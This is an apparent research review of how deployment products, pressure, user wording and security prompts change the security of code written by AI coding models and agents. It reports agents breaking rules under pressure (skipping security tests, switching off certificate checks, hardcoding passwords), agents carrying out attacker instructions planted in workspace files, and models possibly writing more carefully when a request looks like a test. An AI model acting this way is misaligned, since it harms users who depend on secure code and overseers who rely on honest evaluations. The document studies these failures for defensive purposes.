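Flood, a consultant at the security company IOActive, tested two models on the same 730 prompts, both directly and through their makers' coding products, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex App. He gave each program two points for secure code, one for partial protection and none for vulnerable code. The shares of vulnerable programs in the table come from his counts of programs that scored zero.

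| Model and product | Score, model alone | Score, in the product | Vulnerable, model alone | Vulnerable, in the product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Code | 55.9% | 63.4% | 39.5% | 31.4% |
| GPT-5.4, Codex App | 59.5% | 78.7% | 33.8% | 17.1% |

The Codex App halved GPT-5.4's share of vulnerable programs, so a benchmark of the model alone would greatly overestimate how often the app's users get vulnerable code on these prompts. Flood also tested the code editor Cursor, which scored 58.9% with Claude Sonnet 3.5, but he didn't test Sonnet 3.5 on its own.

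The comparison doesn't show which part of a product helps, because each product combines a system prompt, tools and the ability to work in several steps, and Flood didn't vary these separately. His score also comes entirely from static detectors and doesn't measure whether the code works, so a product that wrote more broken code could look safer.

The report is also inconsistent in places. Its summary gives the share of fully vulnerable code across all configurations as 31.6%, but the counts in its ranking work out to 34.3%. IOActive is a consultancy that gains work when companies worry about AI-generated code. That might give it a reason to report alarming averages, but it gives it no obvious reason to exaggerate how much OpenAI's product helps.

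The results show that the starting rate depends on the deployment condition. None of the prompts contained pressure, so the results don't show whether a deadline would raise that rate by the same amount in each condition.

### Temperature and plain chance

A product can also set the model's temperature. Flood tested 20 models at five temperatures between 0 and 1 and found that each model's best and worst scores differed by 0.4 to 3.1 points. He concludes that temperature is "a significant security parameter".

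For a single model, this is hard to distinguish from chance. When Flood ran the same 20 models five times at a temperature of 1, each model's best and worst runs were 6.65 points apart on average. The models scored higher in these repeated runs than in the temperature test, so the tasks or the scoring must have differed, which makes the comparison rough. The report also lists one DeepSeek model under two "optimal" temperatures.

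Of the 20 models, 17 scored higher at a temperature of 1 than at 0, two scored lower and one scored the same. A split this uneven would be very unlikely if temperature had no effect (p ≈ 0.0007). But the average gain was only 0.6 points, too little to matter to most developers.

In repeated runs with the same prompt and temperature, the same model scored full marks in one run and zero in another on 13.8% of the tests. This variation makes a framing effect hard to judge from experience, because a developer who adds a deadline and gets a concatenated query might have got one without the deadline.

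### Features that people once got wrong

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, tested agents inside real software projects. "Vibe coding" means describing a program in ordinary words and accepting the agent's code with little review. Their benchmark, SusVibes, has 186 tasks from 100 open-source Python projects. Each task asks for a feature that human programmers first wrote with a vulnerability and later repaired. The researchers built the tasks in five steps:

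1. They took the project as it stood just before the repair and had an agent delete the vulnerable feature.
2. A second agent wrote a request for the missing feature in the style of a GitHub issue, without mentioning security.
3. A third agent compared the request with the repaired code line by line. If the repair went beyond the request, the researchers deleted a larger part of the project and wrote a new request.
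4. They kept the task only if the old vulnerable code passed the functional tests but failed the security tests, while the repaired code passed both.
5. People checked that the security tests looked for a security property and not for one particular way of writing the code.

This process used about 20,000 records of repaired vulnerabilities. The resulting tasks are much larger than the shop's lookup. The average project has 236,000 lines of code, and the human solution changes 175 of them.

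The researchers combined four models with three agent frameworks, which give a model tools and let it work in a loop. Each agent had one attempt per task and up to 200 steps. The table gives the share of tasks with a working solution, then the secure-and-functional rate.

| Framework | Claude Sonnet 4 | Kimi K2 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-agent | 57.0%; 11.8% | 21.5%; 5.4% | 18.3%; 6.5% | 37.1%; 12.9% |
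| OpenHands | 53.2%; 11.8% | 36.0%; 9.1% | 19.9%; 8.1% | 50.5%; 10.8% |
| Claude Code | 41.4%; 5.9% | 40.3%; 8.6% | 12.9%; 3.8% | 34.9%; 6.5% |

Depending on the combination, between 59% and 86% of the working solutions were vulnerable. In one example, an agent rewrote the function that checks passwords in Django, a framework for building websites. The new function gave the right answers but returned immediately for some accounts, so an attacker could time the replies to find out which usernames exist. An agent that runs only functional tests would likely miss such a flaw.

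These rates don't represent everyday coding, because every task is one where a human programmer had already introduced a vulnerability. The agents' instructions also included a general reminder to consider security, even in the baseline. An experiment that added pressure to SusVibes would need to keep that reminder the same with and without pressure.

In Zhao and colleagues' comparison of agents, the choice of framework had a modest effect on security. On tasks that all three frameworks solved, 23.3% of solutions were secure with SWE-agent, 20.1% with OpenHands and 17.4% with Claude Code. Flood's finding that Claude Code improved a model's score is consistent with this, because he compared it with the model alone, not with other agents.

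Working across several files made tasks harder, but it had no clear effect on the security of working code. Using SWE-agent, the four models together solved 39% of the tasks that required changes to one file and 20% of those that required changes to several. Of the working solutions, 28% were secure on single-file tasks and 22% on multi-file tasks. There were only 45 working solutions to multi-file tasks, so that gap could easily be due to chance (p ≈ 0.4).

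Gemini 3 Pro, the newest model in the table, wrote far more working code than Gemini 2.5 Pro, but its secure-and-functional rate rose less. With OpenHands, the share of solutions that worked rose from 19.9% to 50.5%, but the secure-and-functional rate rose only from 8.1% to 10.8%, so the vulnerable share of working solutions rose from 59% to 79%. With SWE-agent, that share stayed at about 65%.

Part of the rise with OpenHands may come from harder tasks that only the newer model could solve. On tasks that all four models solved, 30.4% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's solutions were secure, compared with 21.4% of Gemini 3 Pro's. But Gemini 2.5 Pro solved at most 37 tasks with any framework, so this gap reflects only a few programs. Both models date from 2025, and the figures may not hold for their successors.

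### Pressure that builds up during a task

Jiang and Tang (2026), in *Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure*, studied a kind of pressure that single prompts mostly miss. They argue that agents come under "agentic pressure" when the permitted ways of finishing a task run out as the work goes on. They name three sources, illustrated here with invented coding examples:

- **Resource scarcity:** the agent lacks the time, money or steps to follow every rule. With two steps left, it might skip a security test.
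- **Environmental friction:** tools fail, information is missing or a rigid rule blocks progress. After several failed connections, an agent might switch off certificate checks.
- **Social inducement:** the user stresses the urgency, pleads or gives orders, or a forbidden shortcut becomes available. An agent might put a password in the code because the user's manager is waiting.

None of Jiang and Tang's own tasks measured the security of code. Their 1,000 test cases involved planning trips, calling online services, using websites and giving medical advice. Some of the websites were for software development, but Jiang and Tang scored whether agents followed rules and reached their goals.

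| Model | Rules followed, low pressure | Rules followed, high pressure | Goals reached, low pressure | Goals reached, high pressure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 71.1% | 54.5% | 60.9% | 69.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.2% | 46.8% | 66.3% | 58.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 43.1% | 39.7% | 48.1% | 50.0% |
| Qwen3 32B | 45.8% | 32.8% | 12.2% | 11.6% |
| Qwen3 8B | 42.6% | 32.2% | 13.1% | 9.2% |

All five models followed fewer rules under high pressure, but this is not a framing effect, because the high-pressure cases set the user's goal against a rule, as a trade-off demand does. Some had no permitted solution. In one, the agent had to get the user to Tokyo by nine in the morning without booking a flight, and no train would arrive in time. Jiang and Tang describe the same deadlock without urgent wording, in which the agent refused instead of booking the flight, but this is a single example.

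In another experiment, which bears more directly on wording, they used a separate call to the model to remove emotional language and raw error messages, and passed only the remaining facts to the model that made the plan. GPT-4o's rule-following still fell by 14.6 points under high pressure, compared with 16.6 points without this filter. Gemini 2.5 Pro's fell by 12.5 points instead of 22.4.

Urgent wording and cluttered error messages explain little of GPT-4o's decline and less than half of Gemini's. The conflict between the goal and the rule probably explains much of the rest. The published averages have no confidence intervals, so GPT-4o's two-point difference may be due to chance.

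Jiang and Tang also conclude that agents strategically give up safety to reach their goals, and that better reasoning makes this worse. The evidence for both claims is mixed. Under high pressure, GPT-4o reached more goals and Llama slightly more, but the other three models reached fewer. Qwen3 8B, the smallest model, lost about the same proportion of its rule-following as GPT-4o (24% and 23%), and Llama lost much less than either.

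In a preliminary test without added urgency, agents broke more of the planning rules when the researchers extended trip-planning tasks beyond 50 steps or made the tools fail at random. A coding agent faces similar conditions when it has a long task and a build that keeps failing. If these results carry over to code, an experiment that varies only the opening request could miss much of the pressure an agent faces. But they may not carry over to explicit security rules that the agent can follow, since Saebo and colleagues' coding agents mostly kept to such rules over 12 steps.

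### What the user tells an agent to trust

A user's wording can also affect whether an agent acts on material that an attacker has planted. *APEX-Harm* (Yang, Bibi and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on finance, law and consulting tasks in shared workspaces of 115 to 328 files, and measured whether the agent carried out an attacker's instruction, such as disclosing a client's details. Resisting such instructions is different from writing secure code, and a model could do well at one and badly at the other.

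One comparison comes close to isolating the effect of the user's wording. While the agent worked, the attacker's software altered files in the workspace to make the agent run a harmful program. The attack succeeded in 25% of runs when the user gave the agent permission to follow instructions found in files, and in 20% when the user did not. Each condition had 180 runs, so the difference is about nine successful attacks and could easily be due to chance (p ≈ 0.26).

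The user's request seemed to matter much more when it named the harmful program. When users unknowingly asked the agent to run a script that the attacker had supplied or replaced, the attack succeeded in 73% to 84% of runs. GPT-6 Astra never followed an instruction planted in a file, but the attack succeeded in all 15 of its runs when the user named a replaced script that needed no further information.

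The type of attack changed along with the request, so the wording may not explain the whole jump. Each model also attempted each case only once. Still, the results fit the idea that agents give a user's direct request more weight than text they find in a file. If the same is true of pressure, a developer who demands a quick fix might influence the code more than a comment in the repository making the same demand.

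Yang and colleagues also found that agents often completed the user's task correctly while carrying out the attack. A correct result is therefore not evidence that the agent acted safely, just as passing functional tests is not evidence that code is secure.

### Crossing framing with deployment

A direct test would try every wording on every model in every deployment condition. The smallest version would have one model attempt the same tasks with and without a deadline, both from a single prompt and as an agent. The invented results below show what researchers would look for.

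| Insecure output rate | Neutral | Deadline | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single prompt | 30% | 36% | 6 points |
| Agent in the repository | 40% | 42% | 2 points |

The quantity of interest is the interaction, which is the agent's difference minus the single prompt's difference:

(42% − 40%) − (36% − 30%) = −4 percentage points

In this example, the agent writes more insecure code than the single-prompt setup under both wordings, but the deadline does less harm to the agent's code. A team that applied the single-prompt result to its agent would overestimate the harm from deadlines and underestimate the overall risk. If the interaction were close to zero, with a narrow confidence interval, single-prompt experiments would be a good guide to how deadlines affect agents.

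Whether a deadline affects agents differently from single prompts can depend on the scale used to measure the effect. Suppose a deadline raises the rate of insecure code from 10% to 15% for single prompts and from 60% to 65% for agents. The increase is five percentage points in both cases, so there is no interaction on that scale, but the relative increase is larger for single prompts (a ratio of 1.5) than for agents (1.08). Researchers should choose the scale before they see the results.

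Testing more models would show whether the interaction is general or specific to one model. Flood's data also contain a different interaction, between model and product. The product lowered the share of vulnerable programs by about 17 percentage points for GPT-5.4 and 8 for Claude Opus 4.6, a gap unlikely to be due to chance (p ≈ 0.01). But the two products also differ, so the gap may have little to do with the models.

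Moving from a single prompt to an agent changes many things at once, so a fuller experiment would add them one at a time. Researchers could start with the request and the relevant files in one prompt, then add the product's system prompt, then let the model search and edit the repository, and finally let it run tests. At each stage, they should run the same functional and security tests on the finished project. Zhao and colleagues' tasks would suit this design because their tests run on the final code, however the model produced it.

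The experiment would have to be large, because an interaction combines the uncertainty of two differences. If a fifth of SusVibes's 186 tasks changed result between the two wordings, the estimated effect of a deadline would have a margin of error of about six points with a single run of each wording. The margin on the interaction would be about nine points, too wide to detect the interaction in the invented example. More tasks would reduce both margins, as would repeated runs, which average out some of the randomness.

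### Whether the model can tell that it is a test

A model might also write more careful code when a request looks like an evaluation. If this happened equally often under both wordings, the experiment would underestimate how often the model writes insecure code but might still get the effect of the deadline roughly right. If the deadline itself made the request look artificial, the estimate of its effect could also be wrong.

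Suppose a model in real use writes insecure code for 30% of neutral requests and 40% of requests with a deadline. In the experiment, it treats half of the deadline requests as tests and writes insecure code for only 20% of those. The measured rate for deadline requests is then the average of 40% and 20%, or 30%, the same as for neutral requests, so the deadline appears to have no effect.

Zhao and colleagues had an agent write their requests like ordinary GitHub issues and told it not to mention the tests. These precautions might help, but a well-known project with a central function missing may still look odd, and because the projects are public, a model may have memorized the repaired code during training.

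Jiang and Tang's scenarios are easier to recognise as fiction. In one, a user at a remote research station in a blizzard begs the agent to unlock a medicine cabinet for a dying colleague. The researchers acknowledge that the stakes are hypothetical and argue that their results are therefore a "conservative lower bound" on the real risk. This doesn't follow, because a model that takes a scenario for fiction may break its rules more readily than it would with a real patient.

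Researchers could reduce the problem by adding the deadline to requests from real coding sessions and asking independent readers which versions look like tests. If the deadline had the same effect whether or not a request looked like a test, test awareness would be a less likely explanation for the result. Researchers could also search the model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested, although test awareness may not appear there.

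## Security instructions and hardened models

If a threat or a missing detail can make code less secure, a sentence about security might help. "Write secure code" makes an implicit security requirement explicit, so an insecure program no longer satisfies the request. "You are a security expert" is framing, because it rules out no program. It can work only by making the model imitate more careful programmers. The user can add either sentence to a request, or the operator can put it in the system prompt.

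### What users ask for

Users rarely add a security instruction themselves. *WildCode Revisited* examined 82,843 real ChatGPT conversations from April 2023 to May 2024 that contained code. An automatic classifier labelled 8,017 opening requests in the English conversations as code generation and 21 as secure coding. A static analyser flagged ChatGPT's code in 1,214 of the English conversations, but only six follow-up messages in those conversations were about secure coding.

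The classifier probably missed some security concerns. For example, it might have counted a request for ChatGPT to stop customers seeing each other's orders as a bug fix. Users' habits may also have changed since 2024. But with numbers this low, users will usually leave out a security reminder if they have to type it themselves, whereas an operator needs to write it only once.

### Reminders, named weaknesses and personas

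*Benchmarking Prompt Engineering Techniques for Secure Code Generation with GPT Models*, from February 2025, tested many such additions on three OpenAI models that are now old. It used 202 Python tasks chosen because they tend to produce flaws, with ten answers per task. An answer counted as insecure only if both static analysers, Semgrep and CodeQL, found the weakness the task was likely to provoke.

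| Addition to the request | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.0% | 7.7% | 7.4% |
| Reminder to follow best practices for secure code | 6.9% | 5.2% | 4.5% |
| Descriptions of the likely weaknesses | 7.3% | 5.5% | Not tested |
| Persona: a software security expert | 6.0% | 5.0% | Not tested |
| Persona: a "very security-aware" developer who avoids weaknesses | 6.4% | 4.1% | 3.3% |
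| Request for secure code, with step-by-step reasoning | 6.8% | 4.0% | Not tested |
| Self-review of the finished code | 4.5% | 3.9% | 2.6% |
| Security-aware persona, then self-review | 4.7% | 3.0% | 2.3% |
| Order to include the weakness | 10.1% | 17.4% | 18.8% |

The security-aware persona lowered GPT-4o's insecure output rate by 56%, or about four percentage points. It also included an instruction to avoid weaknesses, so it combined framing with a reminder. The security-expert persona is closer to pure framing. It helped GPT-4o mini less and had no effect on GPT-3.5 Turbo, whose code became slightly worse with most of the prompt additions.

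Naming the likely weaknesses in the prompt worked no better than a general reminder, even though it shows the model which safeguards the code needs and the names came from the dataset's own labels, which a developer wouldn't have. On GPT-4o mini, the two approaches differed by only about six programs in 2,020, and the paper reports no significance tests.

The last row of the table suggests that the true rates were much higher. When the prompt ordered GPT-4o to write the flaw, both analysers found it in fewer than one program in five. The model may have failed to write the flaw in some of the other programs, but the analysers probably missed many flaws too.

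GPT-4o mini was the only model for which the researchers checked whether the code still worked, using HumanEval's short exercises. Its first answers were correct 86.8% of the time with nothing added to the prompt and 86.7% with the security-aware persona. The persona therefore had almost no effect on correctness in easy tasks. But neither analyser found any security flaws in the HumanEval programs, so the test can't show whether adding safeguards breaks harder programs.

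In an older experiment, described in *Ocassionally Secure* (2024), Elgedawy, Gautam and colleagues found that a persona could backfire. Researchers played a developer asking four chatbots for parts of an online shop, so the persona described the user instead of the model. In one version, the developer's introduction ended with "Writing secure code is very important to me." With this version, reviewers found fewer security problems in code from GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google's Bard, but more in code from Google's Gemini, where the count rose from 12 to 20.

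Gemini's rise from an average of 2.0 to 2.9 problems per program is weak evidence. It could easily be due to chance, because Gemini wrote only six working programs without the sentence and seven with it, for partly different tasks. Five of the 20 problems in the programs written with the sentence were a lack of logging or monitoring, which does not by itself let an attacker in. The security-minded developer's requests also contained extra security notes, such as a request to hash passwords, so the sentence was not the only change.

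*WildCode Revisited* tested similar additions on 1,126 real requests, chosen because ChatGPT's original answers had contained flaws. Five newer models answered each request as written, in the persona of a "security researcher", with a warning that the code had a security issue, or with an analyser's list of issues. The paper reports that the list most consistently lowered its risk score, while the persona gave no reliable benefit.

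But the risk score is the average severity of the flaws found, so it doesn't measure how many there were. Suppose a set of programs contains ten serious flaws, each weighted 5, and ten minor ones, each weighted 1. The score is 3. An instruction that removed all the minor flaws would raise it to 5, even though the code had improved. After correction for multiple comparisons, severity did not differ significantly between the list of issues and the original requests. The researchers didn't test whether the programs worked.

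### Reasoning and self-review

Step-by-step reasoning gives the model a chance to identify a safeguard before it writes the code. In the February 2025 benchmark, the prompt for this technique also included a request for secure code. GPT-4o mini had a rate of 4.0% with this prompt and 4.2% with the request alone, a difference of about four programs in 2,020. Nearly all of the prompt's effect therefore came from the request for security.

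Self-review takes two more calls to the model, one to find security problems in the finished code and another to fix them. It helped all three models, including GPT-3.5 Turbo. A second round helped GPT-4o mini less than the first, lowering the rate from 3.9% to 3.2%, and a third did not lower it further.

Self-review also broke code, lowering GPT-4o mini's share of correct first answers on HumanEval from 86.8% to 76.7%. The researchers suggest that attempts to secure the code may be responsible. Another possible cause is that the review prompts, as printed, contain the code but not the original request, so the model may change behaviour that the user needed. In their own trial of a tool based on this method, the developers found that it often added more than ten seconds, even for short code, and made answers too wordy.

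Leaving out the original request could help when the user applies pressure, because the reviewer can't react to a deadline or threat it never sees. Security is also the review's only stated goal, so no other demand competes with it. Nobody has tested whether this protects the code, and a fair test would have to check that the reviewed program still does what the user asked.

### A later comparison without a gain

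The early results did not hold up in a broader comparison. Kharma, Sabbah and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Evaluation of LLM-Generated Code Security Across Prompting Methods*, gave five models from 2024 the same 200 tasks in each of four programming languages. Each prompting method produced 4,000 programs, which the researchers checked with SonarQube, another static analyser. The table gives the number of vulnerabilities found. The last two columns are calculated from the paper's counts.

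| Prompt | C | C++ | Java | Python | Total | Per 1,000 lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task only | 74 | 48 | 59 | 21 | 202 | 1.64 |
| Request for secure code | 73 | 48 | 92 | 28 | 241 | 1.81 |
| Step-by-step reasoning about security, with a review | 66 | 51 | 79 | 32 | 228 | 1.67 |
| The same, with relevant weaknesses listed | 83 | 52 | 83 | 40 | 258 | 1.75 |

Kharma and colleagues found no statistically significant reduction in vulnerabilities with any method. The longest prompt, which listed the weaknesses to avoid, produced the most vulnerabilities. Most of the increase came from longer programs, since the code grew by 19% and vulnerabilities per line by only 7%. In C, the extra lines included error handling and comments.

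In Java, the plain request for secure code raised the number of flaws from 59 to 92, the clearest change in the table. If each flaw arose independently, chance would produce a gap this large less than 1% of the time. The evidence is weaker than that suggests, because this is the largest of 12 changes in the table and one model can add many flaws by repeating the same mistake.

These results conflict less with the earlier benchmark than they seem to. Both experiments included the same version of GPT-4o. Without security instructions, Kharma and colleagues found only four vulnerabilities in its 200 Python programs, too few for them to detect even a halving. Many of their tasks were algorithm or mathematics exercises, with few opportunities for a serious flaw. Their experiment is better evidence that long security prompts don't reliably help than that short ones never work. They didn't test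 whether the programs worked, so their results can't show how many were both secure and functional.

### An optimised system prompt

Instead of guessing which instruction will help, researchers can search for one. Einstein, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SecureForge*, did this at Stanford University for ten models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Their method has four steps:

1. A language model turns entries in the CWE catalogue into ordinary Python tasks and removes any mention of a vulnerability.
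2. The model under test attempts each task. The researchers keep the task if Semgrep flags any of the answers.
3. A language model rewrites each of these tasks again and again, producing about 80,000 requests in total.
4. An optimiser called GEPA tries out a system prompt, shows GPT-5.4 the flawed programs and Semgrep's warnings, and asks it for a better prompt. It repeats this and keeps the best candidates.

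The third step favours risky requests without discarding all the others. A rewritten task replaces the current one if it produces flawed code at least as often. Otherwise, the chance of replacement is the rewrite's failure rate divided by the current task's. For example, a rewrite that fails 20% of the time has a 50% chance of replacing a task that fails 40% of the time. Because each rewrite starts from the last accepted task, the tasks drift further from the original than repeated paraphrases of it would.

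The researchers then tested the optimised system prompt on 250 tasks they had kept back. *Custom Prompts for Safer Code*, a newsletter article on the research, reports average results for programs that passed their functional tests. Semgrep flagged 20.1% of these programs when the prompt asked for secure code and listed the weaknesses to avoid, and 11.8% with the optimised system prompt. For GPT-5.4, the rate was 15.8% with a security instruction and 10.1% with the optimised system prompt.

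The share of programs that passed the functional tests hardly changed. For the leading commercial models, the share that both passed and had no Semgrep warnings rose significantly. This is the strongest result for any security instruction discussed here, because the experiment measured function and security on the same programs. The functional tests were weak, though, because a language model wrote them and the model under test could see them while it wrote the code.

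The paper's reported reduction of up to 48% may be too high. The researchers chose the tasks because a model had failed them, and some of those failures happened by chance and would not recur on a second attempt. If the baseline failure rate comes from the answers used to choose the tasks, it would fall somewhat even with a system prompt that had no effect. The comparison with other security instructions is more reliable, because all of them were tested on the same tasks.

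Those other instructions were weaker than their names suggest. The "Secure" instruction, as printed in the appendix, is a request for production code without debugging traces, with no mention of security. The version that listed weaknesses did include a request for secure code. A well-written reminder might have come closer to the optimised prompt.

Semgrep was also used both to optimise the prompt and to evaluate the resulting code. The optimised prompt may therefore have led the models to avoid the patterns that Semgrep recognises rather than the flaws themselves, a problem that Lunghi and colleagues found with other analyser-guided methods. Code injection and missing login checks were exceptions to the general improvement. Einstein and colleagues suggest that authentication depends on design decisions that a program in a single file may not capture.

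On 203 tasks that the optimiser had never seen, taken from real sessions with coding agents, the prompt raised the share of programs that passed the tests without warnings by up to 13.5%. However, the models answered each task in a single step rather than working as agents.

An operator has to repeat the search for each model, because a prompt that protects one may not protect another. *PromSec* (2024), by contrast, reports that its optimised prompts transfer between models. Einstein and colleagues put the average cost of a search at $150, but the 50 million tokens they mention would cost $750 at the price they give.

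### Whether the gain survives pressure

These comparisons test whether security instructions help when requests are neutral, not when a model is under pressure. The results depend on the model and the instruction. In the experiment on 400 web applications, listing security requirements reduced the findings, which also supports the claim that security instructions help with neutral requests.

A security reminder may lower the rate of insecure code without reducing the effect of pressure. Suppose pressure raises a model's insecure output rate from 30% to 45%, and a reminder lowers the neutral rate to 20%. If the rate with both the reminder and pressure is 35%, the reminder still prevents ten insecure programs in every 100, but pressure adds 15 percentage points, as it did before. If the rate is 22%, pressure adds only 2 points, so the reminder has also removed most of its effect. To distinguish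 between these outcomes, an experiment needs to test neutral and pressured prompts, each with and without the reminder.

Li and colleagues ran the closest test, in which a general reminder only modestly reduced the security regressions caused by competing requirements and trade-off demands. A reminder might work better against demands that nobody has optimised.

Specific rules look more promising, since Saebo and colleagues' coding agents mostly followed the ones they were given. But the pressure to break those rules came from comments in files, and a user's direct demand might have more effect.

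No published experiment appears to have combined a security reminder with a deadline or a threat from the user. The closest is a prompt in the February 2025 benchmark with a warning that insecure code would "result in a fine". GPT-4o mini's rate was 5.8% with this threat and 5.2% with the reminder to follow best practices, so the threat had no clear advantage over the reminder. Because the threat was itself a demand for security, this result doesn't show whether a reminder still works when the user threatens the model over something else.

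### Training a model to be secure

A stronger claim is that training can make a model write secure code regardless of the request. Researchers have tested this only on small, old models, and the results were discouraging. In the audit by Tessa and colleagues, altered comments made the code from both SVEN and SafeCoder less secure on those systems' own tasks.

A finite set of tests can show only that a trained model holds up against the kinds of pressure the researchers tried. A useful experiment would train a model on neutral and mildly pressured requests, then test it on kinds of pressure absent from its training, including demands that an attacker had optimised against it.

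Even perfect training could not resolve trade-off demands, because no secure program can satisfy them. For these requests, training can at most teach the model to ask who will use the program and to explain the risk.

### Checks after generation

A static analyser checks the program, not the request that produced it. If the shop's order lookup pastes a customer's name into an SQL query, the analyser applies the same rule whether the developer was polite, hurried or threatening. Pressure can still affect the result indirectly if it leads the model to write code in a form that the analyser recognises less reliably.

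Analysers also miss many flaws however the prompt is worded. In the working programs that Elgedawy and colleagues collected, reviewers counted 125 security problems and CodeQL reported 41. Part of that gap exists because the reviewers defined security problems more broadly, including missing logs. But they also counted 14 cases of possible SQL injection, and the paper mentions none in its description of CodeQL's findings. That description mostly covers web programs left in debugging mode, which gives attackers more access.

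Security checkers can disagree widely about the same code. *WildCode Revisited* ran four checkers on about 1,200 regular expressions, the patterns that programs use to search or validate text. A badly designed pattern can take so long to process a hostile input that the program stops responding. One checker flagged more than 560 of the patterns, and another flagged 16. Depending on which checker it used, a team might have hundreds of warnings to investigate or might miss real flaws.

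Developers also have to deal with flaws that were already in the code. In the 203 real coding tasks that Einstein and colleagues collected, Semgrep reported 209 problems in the changed files afterward, 156 of which had been there before. The sessions introduced at least one new problem in 22 tasks and fixed an old one in only four. Reporting only new problems would spare developers most of the warnings, but it would leave the old flaws in place, where an agent could copy them.

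Einstein and colleagues also tested a loop in which Semgrep gives the model the line number of each problem and the model rewrites the program, up to 36 times. Some tasks still had warnings after 30 attempts with the ordinary security instructions, while fewer did after only a few attempts with the optimised system prompt. The two measures therefore work better together, since a good instruction reduces the number of repairs and the check catches some of what the instruction misses.

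Each repair requires another call to the model and can break the program, so functional tests have to be run again. The check protects the code only if a hurried developer can't skip it. A team can prevent skipping by having the project's server run the check and reject any change that fails.
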